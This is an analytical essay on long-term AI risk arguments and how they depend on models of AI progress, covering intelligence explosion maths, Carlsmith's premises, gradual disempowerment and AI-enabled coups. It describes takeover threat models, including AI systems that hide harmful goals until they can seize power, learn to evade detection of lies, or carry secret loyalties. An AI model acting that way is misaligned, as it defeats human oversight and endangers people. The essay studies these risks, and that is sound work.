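# Long-term AI risk arguments and models of AI progress

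## What the risk literature claims and what a progress model is

Long-term AI risk is the risk of permanent, civilisation-wide harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on the subject are concerned about human extinction, the loss of human control over the future, or a small group permanently seizing power. Most of them write about systems that do not exist yet, so their arguments depend on claims about AI progress: when powerful systems will arrive, how fast they will improve after that, how broad their abilities will be, and how far ahead the leading developer will be.

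A progress model describes explicitly how inputs such as computing power and research labour produce AI capability over time, using parameters that researchers can check against data. For most of its history, the risk literature contained few such models. Its central idea dates from around 1960, but researchers began seriously quantifying it only in the past few years.

### The risk literature from Good to 2026

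In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually to take control, as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism that later writers used. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

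*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) states the argument in the form now usually cited, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, quotes it in full. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

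Good's claim that such a machine could design better machines follows more or less from his definition. His claim that this would lead to an explosion does not, because it depends on how fast the machines improve. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the gains shrink from 50 per cent to 25, then 12.5, and so on. The machines keep improving, but none ever reaches two and a half times the ability of the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits further improvement.

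Later writers worked mostly on Good's proviso. They ask whether a system is aligned, which Burden defines as behaving according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps very competently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took as his default scenario an AI that modifies itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. He inferred directly from the speed of this self-improvement that the AI would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. In the standard illustration of misalignment, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it.

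Two levels of ability recur in these arguments. Human-level AI loosely means a system about as able as a person in all areas. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to superintelligence. The pace of this transition is usually called takeoff speed.

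Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed it with admiration in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). In his summary, Bostrom could not exclude a slow takeoff but thought a fast or moderate one deserved serious attention, because a single project might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve its goals on a global scale. Brundage also collected objections, all of which concern progress. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology strongly affects its rate of progress. The AI researcher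 Yoshua Bengio thought that AI might one day hit a wall of complexity. Brundage concluded that only rigorous accounts of what intelligence is, and of how far it can be improved, would resolve these disagreements, and that such accounts might not come.

Eleven years later, Bengio co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is milder than the version some economists use, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. They see three dangers: capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of the systems, and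 the checks on power within and between states and companies could fail. Misalignment matters mainly to the second, but all three get worse as progress speeds up.

### How researchers measure progress

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run experiments and run the finished systems. These uses compete for the same chips, and modellers often track them separately as training, experimental and inference compute.

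Algorithmic efficiency measures how much better methods reduce the need for computing power. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method gets the same result from half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The rate depends a good deal on what is counted. They cite estimates of 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, rather than its first training stage alone.

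*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research and separates efficiency from capability, which people often confuse. In the model, efficiency gains add automated research labour, whereas capability gains add none but raise the limit on what research can achieve while some of the work still needs people.

Capability is harder to measure. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, uses a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues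 name these as the two common measures and warn that both have flaws.

An elasticity ties the quantities together. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed:

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, one per cent more researchers yield about half a per cent more output, and doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 41 per cent if the elasticity stays constant. Elasticities multiply along a path. If one per cent more efficiency gives 0.5 per cent more capability, and one per cent more capability gives 0.8 per cent faster research, the whole path has an elasticity of 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but much of the current dispute over an intelligence explosion is about the real values.

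### Brundage's call for models

Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), from the same year as his review, turned his remark about rigour into a research programme. He wrote that people arguing about intelligence explosions and people arguing about technological unemployment both relied on theories of AI progress, but rarely specified those theories in enough detail for anyone to evaluate the assumptions or extrapolate from them. He examined five literatures to see what a modeller could use.

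Research on AI evaluation had plenty of benchmarks, but they were static, showing how well a system performs but not how the field got there or what another year of effort would achieve. The forecasting literature consisted largely of surveys and predictions about "human-level AI", a target that some of the AI researchers surveyed disliked because machines already far exceed people in some areas and lag in others. Its lessons about method were that short-range technology forecasts tend to be more accurate than long-range ones, that quantitative forecasts tend to be more accurate than qualitative ones, and that in AI, predictions from models had generally done better than predictions from intuition. Psychology offered ways to divide intelligence into abilities, and perhaps hints about which abilities would be hard to build. Technology roadmaps, many of them military, set milestones 5, 10 and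 15 years out, often by intuition, and Brundage knew of no detailed roadmap for AI.

Brundage was fairly generous to the risk literature. He thought it was worth extending Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows faster with more effort applied to improving it (optimization power) and slower with more resistance to that effort (recalcitrance). His reservation was that such ideas often start from an agent that already has human-level or better abilities in certain domains. That starting point is much better suited to studying future catastrophe than to studying AI's economic effects before it reaches that level. It is also a problem for the risk arguments, though Brundage did not press this point, because it skips the stretch between present systems and human-level ones, which is the only one for which anyone has data.

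His own list of ingredients starts with hardware and software, which interact. Faster chips raise the performance that an existing algorithm can reach, and new software can spread a program over more chips. Either can make a task run faster. Cheap computing also lets researchers try more ideas, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. The best available estimate of the relative contributions of hardware and software came from Grace, who had found in several domains that algorithmic progress contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware.

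Brundage's account of AI progress includes human input in two ways. First, a result counts as more progress when it took less hand-tuning, so a modeller has to know how much help a system had. Second, people cause progress by inventing algorithms, and Brundage suggested measuring their effort in something like quality-adjusted research years.

The last component of a progress model is the relation between sub-fields. Having one system that handles language well and another that sees well does not produce a single system that can do a waiter's job. Brundage proposed borrowing from models of human intelligence in which abilities reinforce one another, and adding negative terms for cases where combining two abilities has drawbacks.

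He described nearly all of this in words and estimated no parameters of his own. He also assumed that people would keep doing the research for the foreseeable future, an assumption that has held up less well than anything else in the paper.

### From inputs to risk

Cunningham and colleagues build something close to what Brundage asked for, with one extra arrow. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, L for human research labour, T for training compute, C for AI capability and Y for economic output. Their baseline model, with output added, comes to this:

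dA/dt = f(A, L, C)

C = g(A, T)

Y = h(C)

Researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms together with compute raise capability. AI systems now help with the research, so greater capability in turn helps improve algorithms. This model expresses Good's loop in a form where the strength of each part could be measured. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining acceleration when the loop is strong enough for progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.

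A risk argument needs a longer chain than this, since it ends in harm rather than in economic output:

| Link | What a model has to specify |
|---|---|
| Inputs to research | How much faster algorithms improve with more researchers, more compute or more data |
| Research to capability | How far a gain in efficiency raises what systems can do, and at which tasks |
| Capability back to research | How much better systems speed up the work on their successors |
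| Capability to effects in the world | How soon, and how fully, ability on tests turns into output, money or force |
| Effects to risk | Who or what holds the resulting power, and whether anyone can respond in time |

The links can fail separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which systems rapidly get better at optimising algorithms while the broad abilities that matter to the economy lag behind. This would not support a risk argument that needs a superintelligence in practically every field, though it might lend some support to an argument about cyberattacks. The bottom row also differs in kind from the others. Cunningham and colleagues' model stops at economic output, and where Chan and colleagues go on to discuss lost control or seized power, they do so in prose, with no parameters.

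### Models, forecasts and scenarios

A date forecast attaches a probability to a year, for instance an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. The forecaster may have excellent reasons for the number, but other people can't recover them from it, so they can't work out how it should change if compute growth slows next year. They also have to wait a long time to find out whether the forecast was any good. A scenario instead describes one sequence of events in detail, which helps people notice consequences and prepare for them, but the sequence can be quite improbable even if the description is vivid.

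A progress model links inputs to outputs, so a critic who disputes one parameter can change it and rerun the model. The model can generate dates, and a single run can provide the outline of a scenario. It can also be useful without dates. Brundage gives the example of a model that only sets out the order in which tasks become easy to automate.

Trend extrapolation falls somewhere in between. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites this as a rare success. But the line's only input is time. It works while the causes behind the trend keep growing as before, and it can't show when that growth is about to stop.

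For a research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts to score possible questions from 1 to 5. The question of how to validate forecasts scored highest for importance, at 4.62. "How can we model AI progress?" scored 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, both slightly below the average for all questions. Only nine people scored it, so the difference means little, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that modelling AI progress "has seen few efforts", five years after Brundage had called for them. Much of the formal work on AI takeoff is more recent. Cunningham and colleagues count a framework that Tom Davidson published in 2023 among the early models, and they list the data needed to calibrate their own. They found no data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, which is the most direct measure of how far Good's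 loop has closed.

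## Which steps of the risk arguments depend on progress

Arguments about long-term AI risk can depend on assumptions about when powerful systems will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how broad the systems' abilities will be, and how far ahead the leader will be. They can also depend on assumptions about continuity, which is whether the rise in capability follows earlier trends or breaks from them.

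People often conflate speed, continuity and lead under the name "fast takeoff". Carlsmith (2021) separates them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. AI could improve very quickly and still be on trend, if the trend was already steep, and several developers could go through a fast takeoff at the same time. A fast takeoff also doesn't require AI systems that improve AI. Bostrom described a "hardware overhang", in which so much computing power already exists that capability jumps as soon as someone finds the right software.

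Evidence about one assumption often has no bearing on another. If the leading companies turn out to be a few weeks apart in AI progress, that counts against a takeover by one company's system, but it hardly affects an argument in which thousands of systems from different companies slowly take over the work people do.

### Sudden takeover by a superintelligence

The argument that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made famous has roughly these steps:

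1. Developers build a human-level AI system.
2. That system or its successors become superintelligent.
3. The change is so quick that one system or project gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The system's goals conflict with human survival or human control.
5. The system has reasons to acquire power, and to behave well until it can do so safely.
6. Nobody can reverse the outcome.

The steps up to the decisive advantage concern progress. Part of the case for superintelligence rests on a hardware comparison that Carlsmith repeats from Bostrom. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. Optical signals also travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses. Given those numbers, it would be odd if human ability were the upper limit. But progress toward a much higher limit could still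 be slow, so the comparison supports the claim about superintelligence much better than the claim about speed.

A fast takeoff matters here mainly because it turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose one project reaches human-level AI six months before its nearest rival. If reaching superintelligence takes another three months, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes six years, the rival stays close behind, and governments and everyone else with an interest in the outcome have time to prepare. A superintelligence that arrived slowly might still be able to defeat humanity, but the argument would need some other reason to expect a single winner and an unprepared world.

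The step about goals rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith accepts the thesis but points out that it establishes little, since intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems people build. Whether they do depends on training methods and can't be inferred from a forecast of capability.

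Very little in the argument depends on when superintelligence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a popular version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is a conditional. The conditional could still be true if superintelligence took another century, though fewer people would worry about it.

### Carlsmith's power-seeking argument

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are better than the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He does not assume a fast takeoff or a single winner.

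He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. "Existential catastrophe" in the last row means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity.

| Premise | Probability (2021) | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Progress |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Which tasks need planning agents |
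| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Goals and the state of safety research |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Goals and institutions |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Institutions, takeoff speed and the systems' abilities |
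| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is about a 5 per cent chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070.

Only the premise about feasibility is purely a forecast of progress, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own number. Someone with shorter timelines might put it at 95 per cent. If nothing else changes, the result is:

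0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.075

So a large change of mind about timelines moves the risk estimate from about 5 to 7.5 per cent. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 gives 7.9 per cent, the highest estimate possible from changing this premise alone. A 30 per cent chance gives 2.4 per cent.

Holding the other premises fixed is a simplification, though. Carlsmith notes that fifty years is a long time in which to learn how to control the objectives of AI systems. If the systems come much sooner, researchers will have less time to learn this, so his 40 per cent for the difficulty of alignment should probably rise. Raising it to 50 per cent, and treating feasibility by 2070 as certain, brings the total to 9.9 per cent. Takeoff speed affects the premise about disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks trillion-dollar damage is less likely to grow into a complete loss of control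 if takeoff is slow. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff might raise that premise from 40 to 60 per cent. With his other numbers unchanged, the total is then 7.7 per cent, about the same as if only feasibility by 2070 were raised to near certainty.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent. His note gives only the new total, but a change in timelines alone can't explain the increase. With his original figures for the other premises, the estimate would be only 7.9 per cent even if the AI he describes were certain to arrive. Adding the percentage point or two he would allow for power-seeking scenarios outside the premises still leaves it just under 10.

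He asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. The form of the argument may also bias the answer. People are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each additional premise tends to lower the product, and they may not fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises had come true. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

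The year 2070 isn't essential either. Carlsmith chose it so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see who was right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts his premises, requires the relevant systems to arrive in the not-too-distant future rather than by a particular year. It lists this as a precondition, along with some systems knowing that they are AI systems and being able to tell training from deployment. Misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment are separate claims.

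### Do the arguments need a sudden jump?

By the late 2010s, some people close to the field had noticed that its reasons for concern were changing. Tom Adamczewski described the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). In his account, *Superintelligence* based its case on both the difficulty of alignment and an expected sudden jump in capability. Later writers such as Paul Christiano dropped the jump but kept the difficulty of alignment, and others wrote about misuse or war, which need not involve misalignment. Adamczewski wanted people to say which of these arguments actually moved them, which is a fair question when people remain concerned after dropping the main premise.

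Carlsmith quotes a more specific objection to the classic arguments, which AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made in a 2020 interview. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and AI systems really do tend to develop dangerous goals, people should see signs of this well before the systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in such an alarming way, and they would have time to work on a solution. In the classic arguments, the sudden jump was the reason nobody would get this warning.

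Carlsmith agrees that weak systems would probably misbehave first and that this should worry people greatly, but he doubts that it would be enough. Developers who notice a problem may fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and everyone might think it had gone away. This could happen even if progress in general is slow, because a system that understands why power would be useful may need little more capability to understand why it shouldn't get caught trying to take it.

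Some people would see the warnings and carry on. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem. But he also lists cases in which people did hold back. Accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and nobody clones humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

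Carlsmith sees some of the supposed shift but says his basic concern has always been that very capable agents with the wrong objectives would have reasons to disempower people. That seems a fair reply to Adamczewski, since this concern doesn't assume a jump, but it answers Garfinkel only in part. Without the jump, proponents have to explain why people would fail to act on years of evidence. Carlsmith's explanation is that systems may be deceptive and developers compete with each other. This may be a good explanation, but it concerns goals and institutions, so a critic who once disputed the speed of progress now has to dispute claims about those instead.

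A jump would still make matters worse. Carlsmith expects a rapid rise in capability to leave less time to learn from failures and to make a lead of any given number of months a bigger advantage. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies to people who expect a slow takeoff that nobody knows the speed and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. This is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to think that the worst case is likely.

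### Gradual loss of human influence

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways in which people could lose control without a sudden takeoff. In one, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while people become less able to steer towards what they want, such as safety. In the other, systems that seek influence spread through the economy, and eventually many of them fail together. Carlsmith cites the second as a case in which the catastrophe isn't caused by any single system or by any single decision to deploy one.

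*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the idea without assuming that AI seeks power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

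If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, where rulers depend less on the population and can more easily ignore it.

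Their next steps explain why the problem would grow. Markets and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Economic power also spreads into politics and culture, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Attempts to fix the problem can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food but depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them. People stay rich but lose their influence in the milder outcome, while in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

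None of this requires a misaligned AI system in the usual sense, a jump in capability or a leading project. Kulveit and colleagues stress that every system could do exactly what its user asked while civilisation as a whole drifted away from human interests. Competition drives the process, since a company or state that keeps people in charge loses ground to one that doesn't. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) also observes, in a discussion of rogue AI, that systems need not plot for influence if people hand it over.

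The argument does depend on AI becoming capable across a broad range of social roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost all social functions, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship. If AI did nearly all office work but people still had to build houses and care for the sick, workers would still earn money and states would still need them. The argument would then be much weaker, however fast AI had improved at the tasks it could do. It also depends on AI being cheap enough to replace people in practice, which success on a test doesn't establish.

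*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved. In its example pathway, AI becomes more capable and widely used, people lose paid work, and they end up unable to afford what they need to survive. This pathway is easier to follow than the full argument, but it leaves out the political half, in which the state could pay them.

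Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and a society that slides towards disaster without resisting, and that they include only feedback that makes things worse. People have historically organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes redirected them, and he expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

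The objection identifies a gap, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that people might fail because pressure in one part of society undermines resistance in another. They also propose ways to measure and limit the loss of influence. But neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure. Jedlička's mechanisms make more futures plausible, including ones in which the trend reverses, but he doesn't show which are likely.

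### Seizure of power by a small group

The argument can also work without misalignment if AI systems obey the wrong people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many others to cooperate. The paper notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse orders that an AI workforce might obey.

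Davidson and colleagues start from AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter most for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They describe three routes to a coup. Leaders of a state, an army or a company could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everybody, so that the systems switch sides at the right moment. Or a few people with exclusive access to superhuman AI abilities could use them to build up power until they are ready to act. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

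These routes make different assumptions about the lead. Exclusive access requires one, since superhuman planning is of limited use against opponents who have it too. Davidson and colleagues look at concentration both between AI projects and within the leading one, and either can be high without the other. For example, a company might be only a month ahead of its rivals while three people inside it control everything the new system does. A head of state who replaces soldiers with loyal machines needs no lead over foreign competitors, as long as the domestic opposition has nothing comparable. Secret loyalties may work best without a lead, because they become more useful as more institutions adopt the same system.

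A fast takeoff would make exclusive access more valuable, as in the example of the six-month lead. The other routes could develop over years through a series of procurement decisions. All the routes require AI systems that reliably do what the plotters want. Better techniques for making AI obedient, which are usually expected to lower risk, would therefore help the plotters unless someone also restricts whom the systems obey.

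Davidson and colleagues propose institutional remedies. AI projects would enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several stakeholders. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

### Misuse that outruns defences

In this argument, the danger comes from people who want to cause harm but have no prospect of taking power. Bengio and colleagues include large-scale crime and terrorism among the risks of advanced AI, and mention systems that could make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. This is a long-term risk only if AI makes mass destruction much easier, someone who wants to use it that way gets hold of a capable system, and defences fail to keep up. The damage must also be permanent and affect all of civilisation, a condition that a terrible cyberattack or even a very bad pandemic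 might not meet.

Yampolskiy regards deliberately malicious AI as the strongest case against sceptics. He argues that a sceptic can always dispute a particular accident, but that nothing can be done about someone who builds a dangerous system on purpose. He is right that malicious intent removes the need to show that developers will make mistakes. But saying that nothing can be done goes too far, because a malicious developer still has to obtain the computing power and beat the defenders, who may have better systems.

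This argument needs the least breadth of the five, because a system that was superhuman only at designing viruses could be enough. But it depends heavily on relative speed, since attackers and defenders both get better tools. If AI helped both sides equally, faster progress would make no obvious difference. The concern is that defence often has slow steps. A vaccine has to go through trials and be manufactured, and thousands of hospitals have to install a software update, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

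Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems will eventually get around defences designed by people. Better defences will also need AI, so developers first have to learn to make AI systems safe and aligned. The misuse argument, which seemed independent of the alignment problem, therefore partly depends on it.

The number of new weapons defenders would have to deal with depends on how AI affects research in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They list bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and technologies nobody has yet imagined among the possible results. On this view, part of the problem is that societies would face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Slower progress would bring the same inventions with more time between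 them.

Continuity matters in practice because defenders prepare for what they expect. Bengio and colleagues warn that new abilities sometimes appear without anyone programming them, and that testers often discover them only after release. Tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. These rules don't require a forecast of when AI will reach those capabilities, but someone must notice when it has.

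A large lead can reduce this risk. If one careful developer is years ahead, defenders can use its systems before attackers have anything similar. But the same lead makes it easier for that developer to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing advanced models with several stakeholders. This is much more limited than giving them to everyone, but each additional holder is another place from which a dangerous system could leak.

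### The assumptions compared

| Argument | Arrival date | Takeoff speed | Continuity | Breadth of ability | Size of lead | Premises about goals or institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | None | Fast, or at least moderate | Usually assumes a break from trend | Practically every field | Decisive | The system has harmful goals and hides them |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking case | By 2070, but not essential | Any; fast is worse | Any | Some fields that bring power, plus planning and strategic awareness | None | Alignment is hard; people deploy unsafe systems and fail to correct them |
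| Gradual loss of influence | None | Any; worse if institutions can't keep up | Any | Almost all work and decision-making | None; competition drives it | Institutions neglect people they no longer need; resistance fails |
| Seizure by a small group | None | Any; fast helps exclusive access | Any | Fields that matter for taking power | Large for exclusive access, otherwise small or none | AI obeys a few people; other checks on them fail |
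| Misuse | None | Fast relative to defence | Any; surprises favour attackers | One dangerous field may be enough | None; a careful leader may lower the risk | Someone wants mass harm and gets access; defenders respond too slowly |

Breadth is the only assumption that all five arguments share, though they require very different amounts of it. Good measurements of how capable AI is at different tasks would therefore help assess all five, although the same result could strengthen one argument and weaken another. For example, if AI became superhuman at biology and programming but stayed poor at everything else, the misuse argument would be strong and the gradual disempowerment argument weak. Evidence of a slow, continuous takeoff with several close competitors would most weaken the arguments about sudden takeover and coups by exclusive access.

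Even a model of AI progress that forecast capabilities perfectly through 2070 would leave open the questions in the last column. Some concern whether training gives AI systems the goals that developers intended, and whether a system with other goals would conceal them. The rest concern institutions, such as whether a company would release a system it had doubts about, or whether a government would keep listening to citizens if it didn't need their taxes. Carlsmith's final premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, depends partly on how good a future the AI systems would create, and therefore on what one values.

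The speed of progress can still change how likely the premises in that column are, because it determines how much time there is for safety research and new laws. Yampolskiy argues, against people who say superintelligence is too far away to worry about, that safe methods might take even longer to develop, so a distant arrival date would be no reason to wait. Judging whether he is right would require forecasts of progress in both safety and capability.

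## Diminishing returns and the speed of self-improvement

How much time people have for safety research and new laws depends on how quickly one improvement in AI leads to the next. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort to improve the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. These terms are so general that the formula is nearly true by definition. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion can therefore all accept it while disagreeing about how the two quantities change as systems improve.

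### What Bostrom's formula implies

At first, people supply almost all the optimization power. Bostrom expected a crossover point, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than anyone else does. Take the extreme case in which the system does all the work and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant, R, then

dI/dt = cI / R

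where c is another constant. The solution is exponential growth:

I(t) = I₀ e^(ct/R)

Intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. If the first doubling takes a year, so does the tenth.

Suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = ρ/I, where ρ is a constant. Then

dI/dt = (c/ρ) I²

I(t) = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t/ρ)

The denominator reaches zero at t = ρ/(cI₀), so intelligence goes to infinity as time approaches that point. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

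People can use a model that predicts infinite intelligence at a finite date without believing that prediction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field does believe it. He treats the asymptote as a date by which some factor missing from the model must have become dominant. Until that happens, the curve might still fit well, perhaps over a very large range of capability.

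Ord also retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then digital researchers who run on those computers take over the work. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so computer speed grows without limit as the total time approaches four years. The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

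Recalcitrance may instead rise. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the growing difficulty cancels out the system's growing ability to improve itself, and dI/dt is constant. Intelligence goes up by the same amount each year, so the second doubling takes twice as long as the first. A system can therefore get steadily better at designing its successors while progress slows in percentage terms.

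Bostrom gave several reasons to think recalcitrance could be low around human level. For example, developers might be missing one key idea, or a system that had just learned to read properly might quickly absorb everything people have written. These are reasons to expect a burst of progress, but they don't show that recalcitrance would keep falling afterwards, and Bostrom had no measurements that could show this.

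### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to use evidence to address how quickly AI could improve itself. His central concept is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much cognitive ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Elsewhere he compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average and grows if each causes slightly more.

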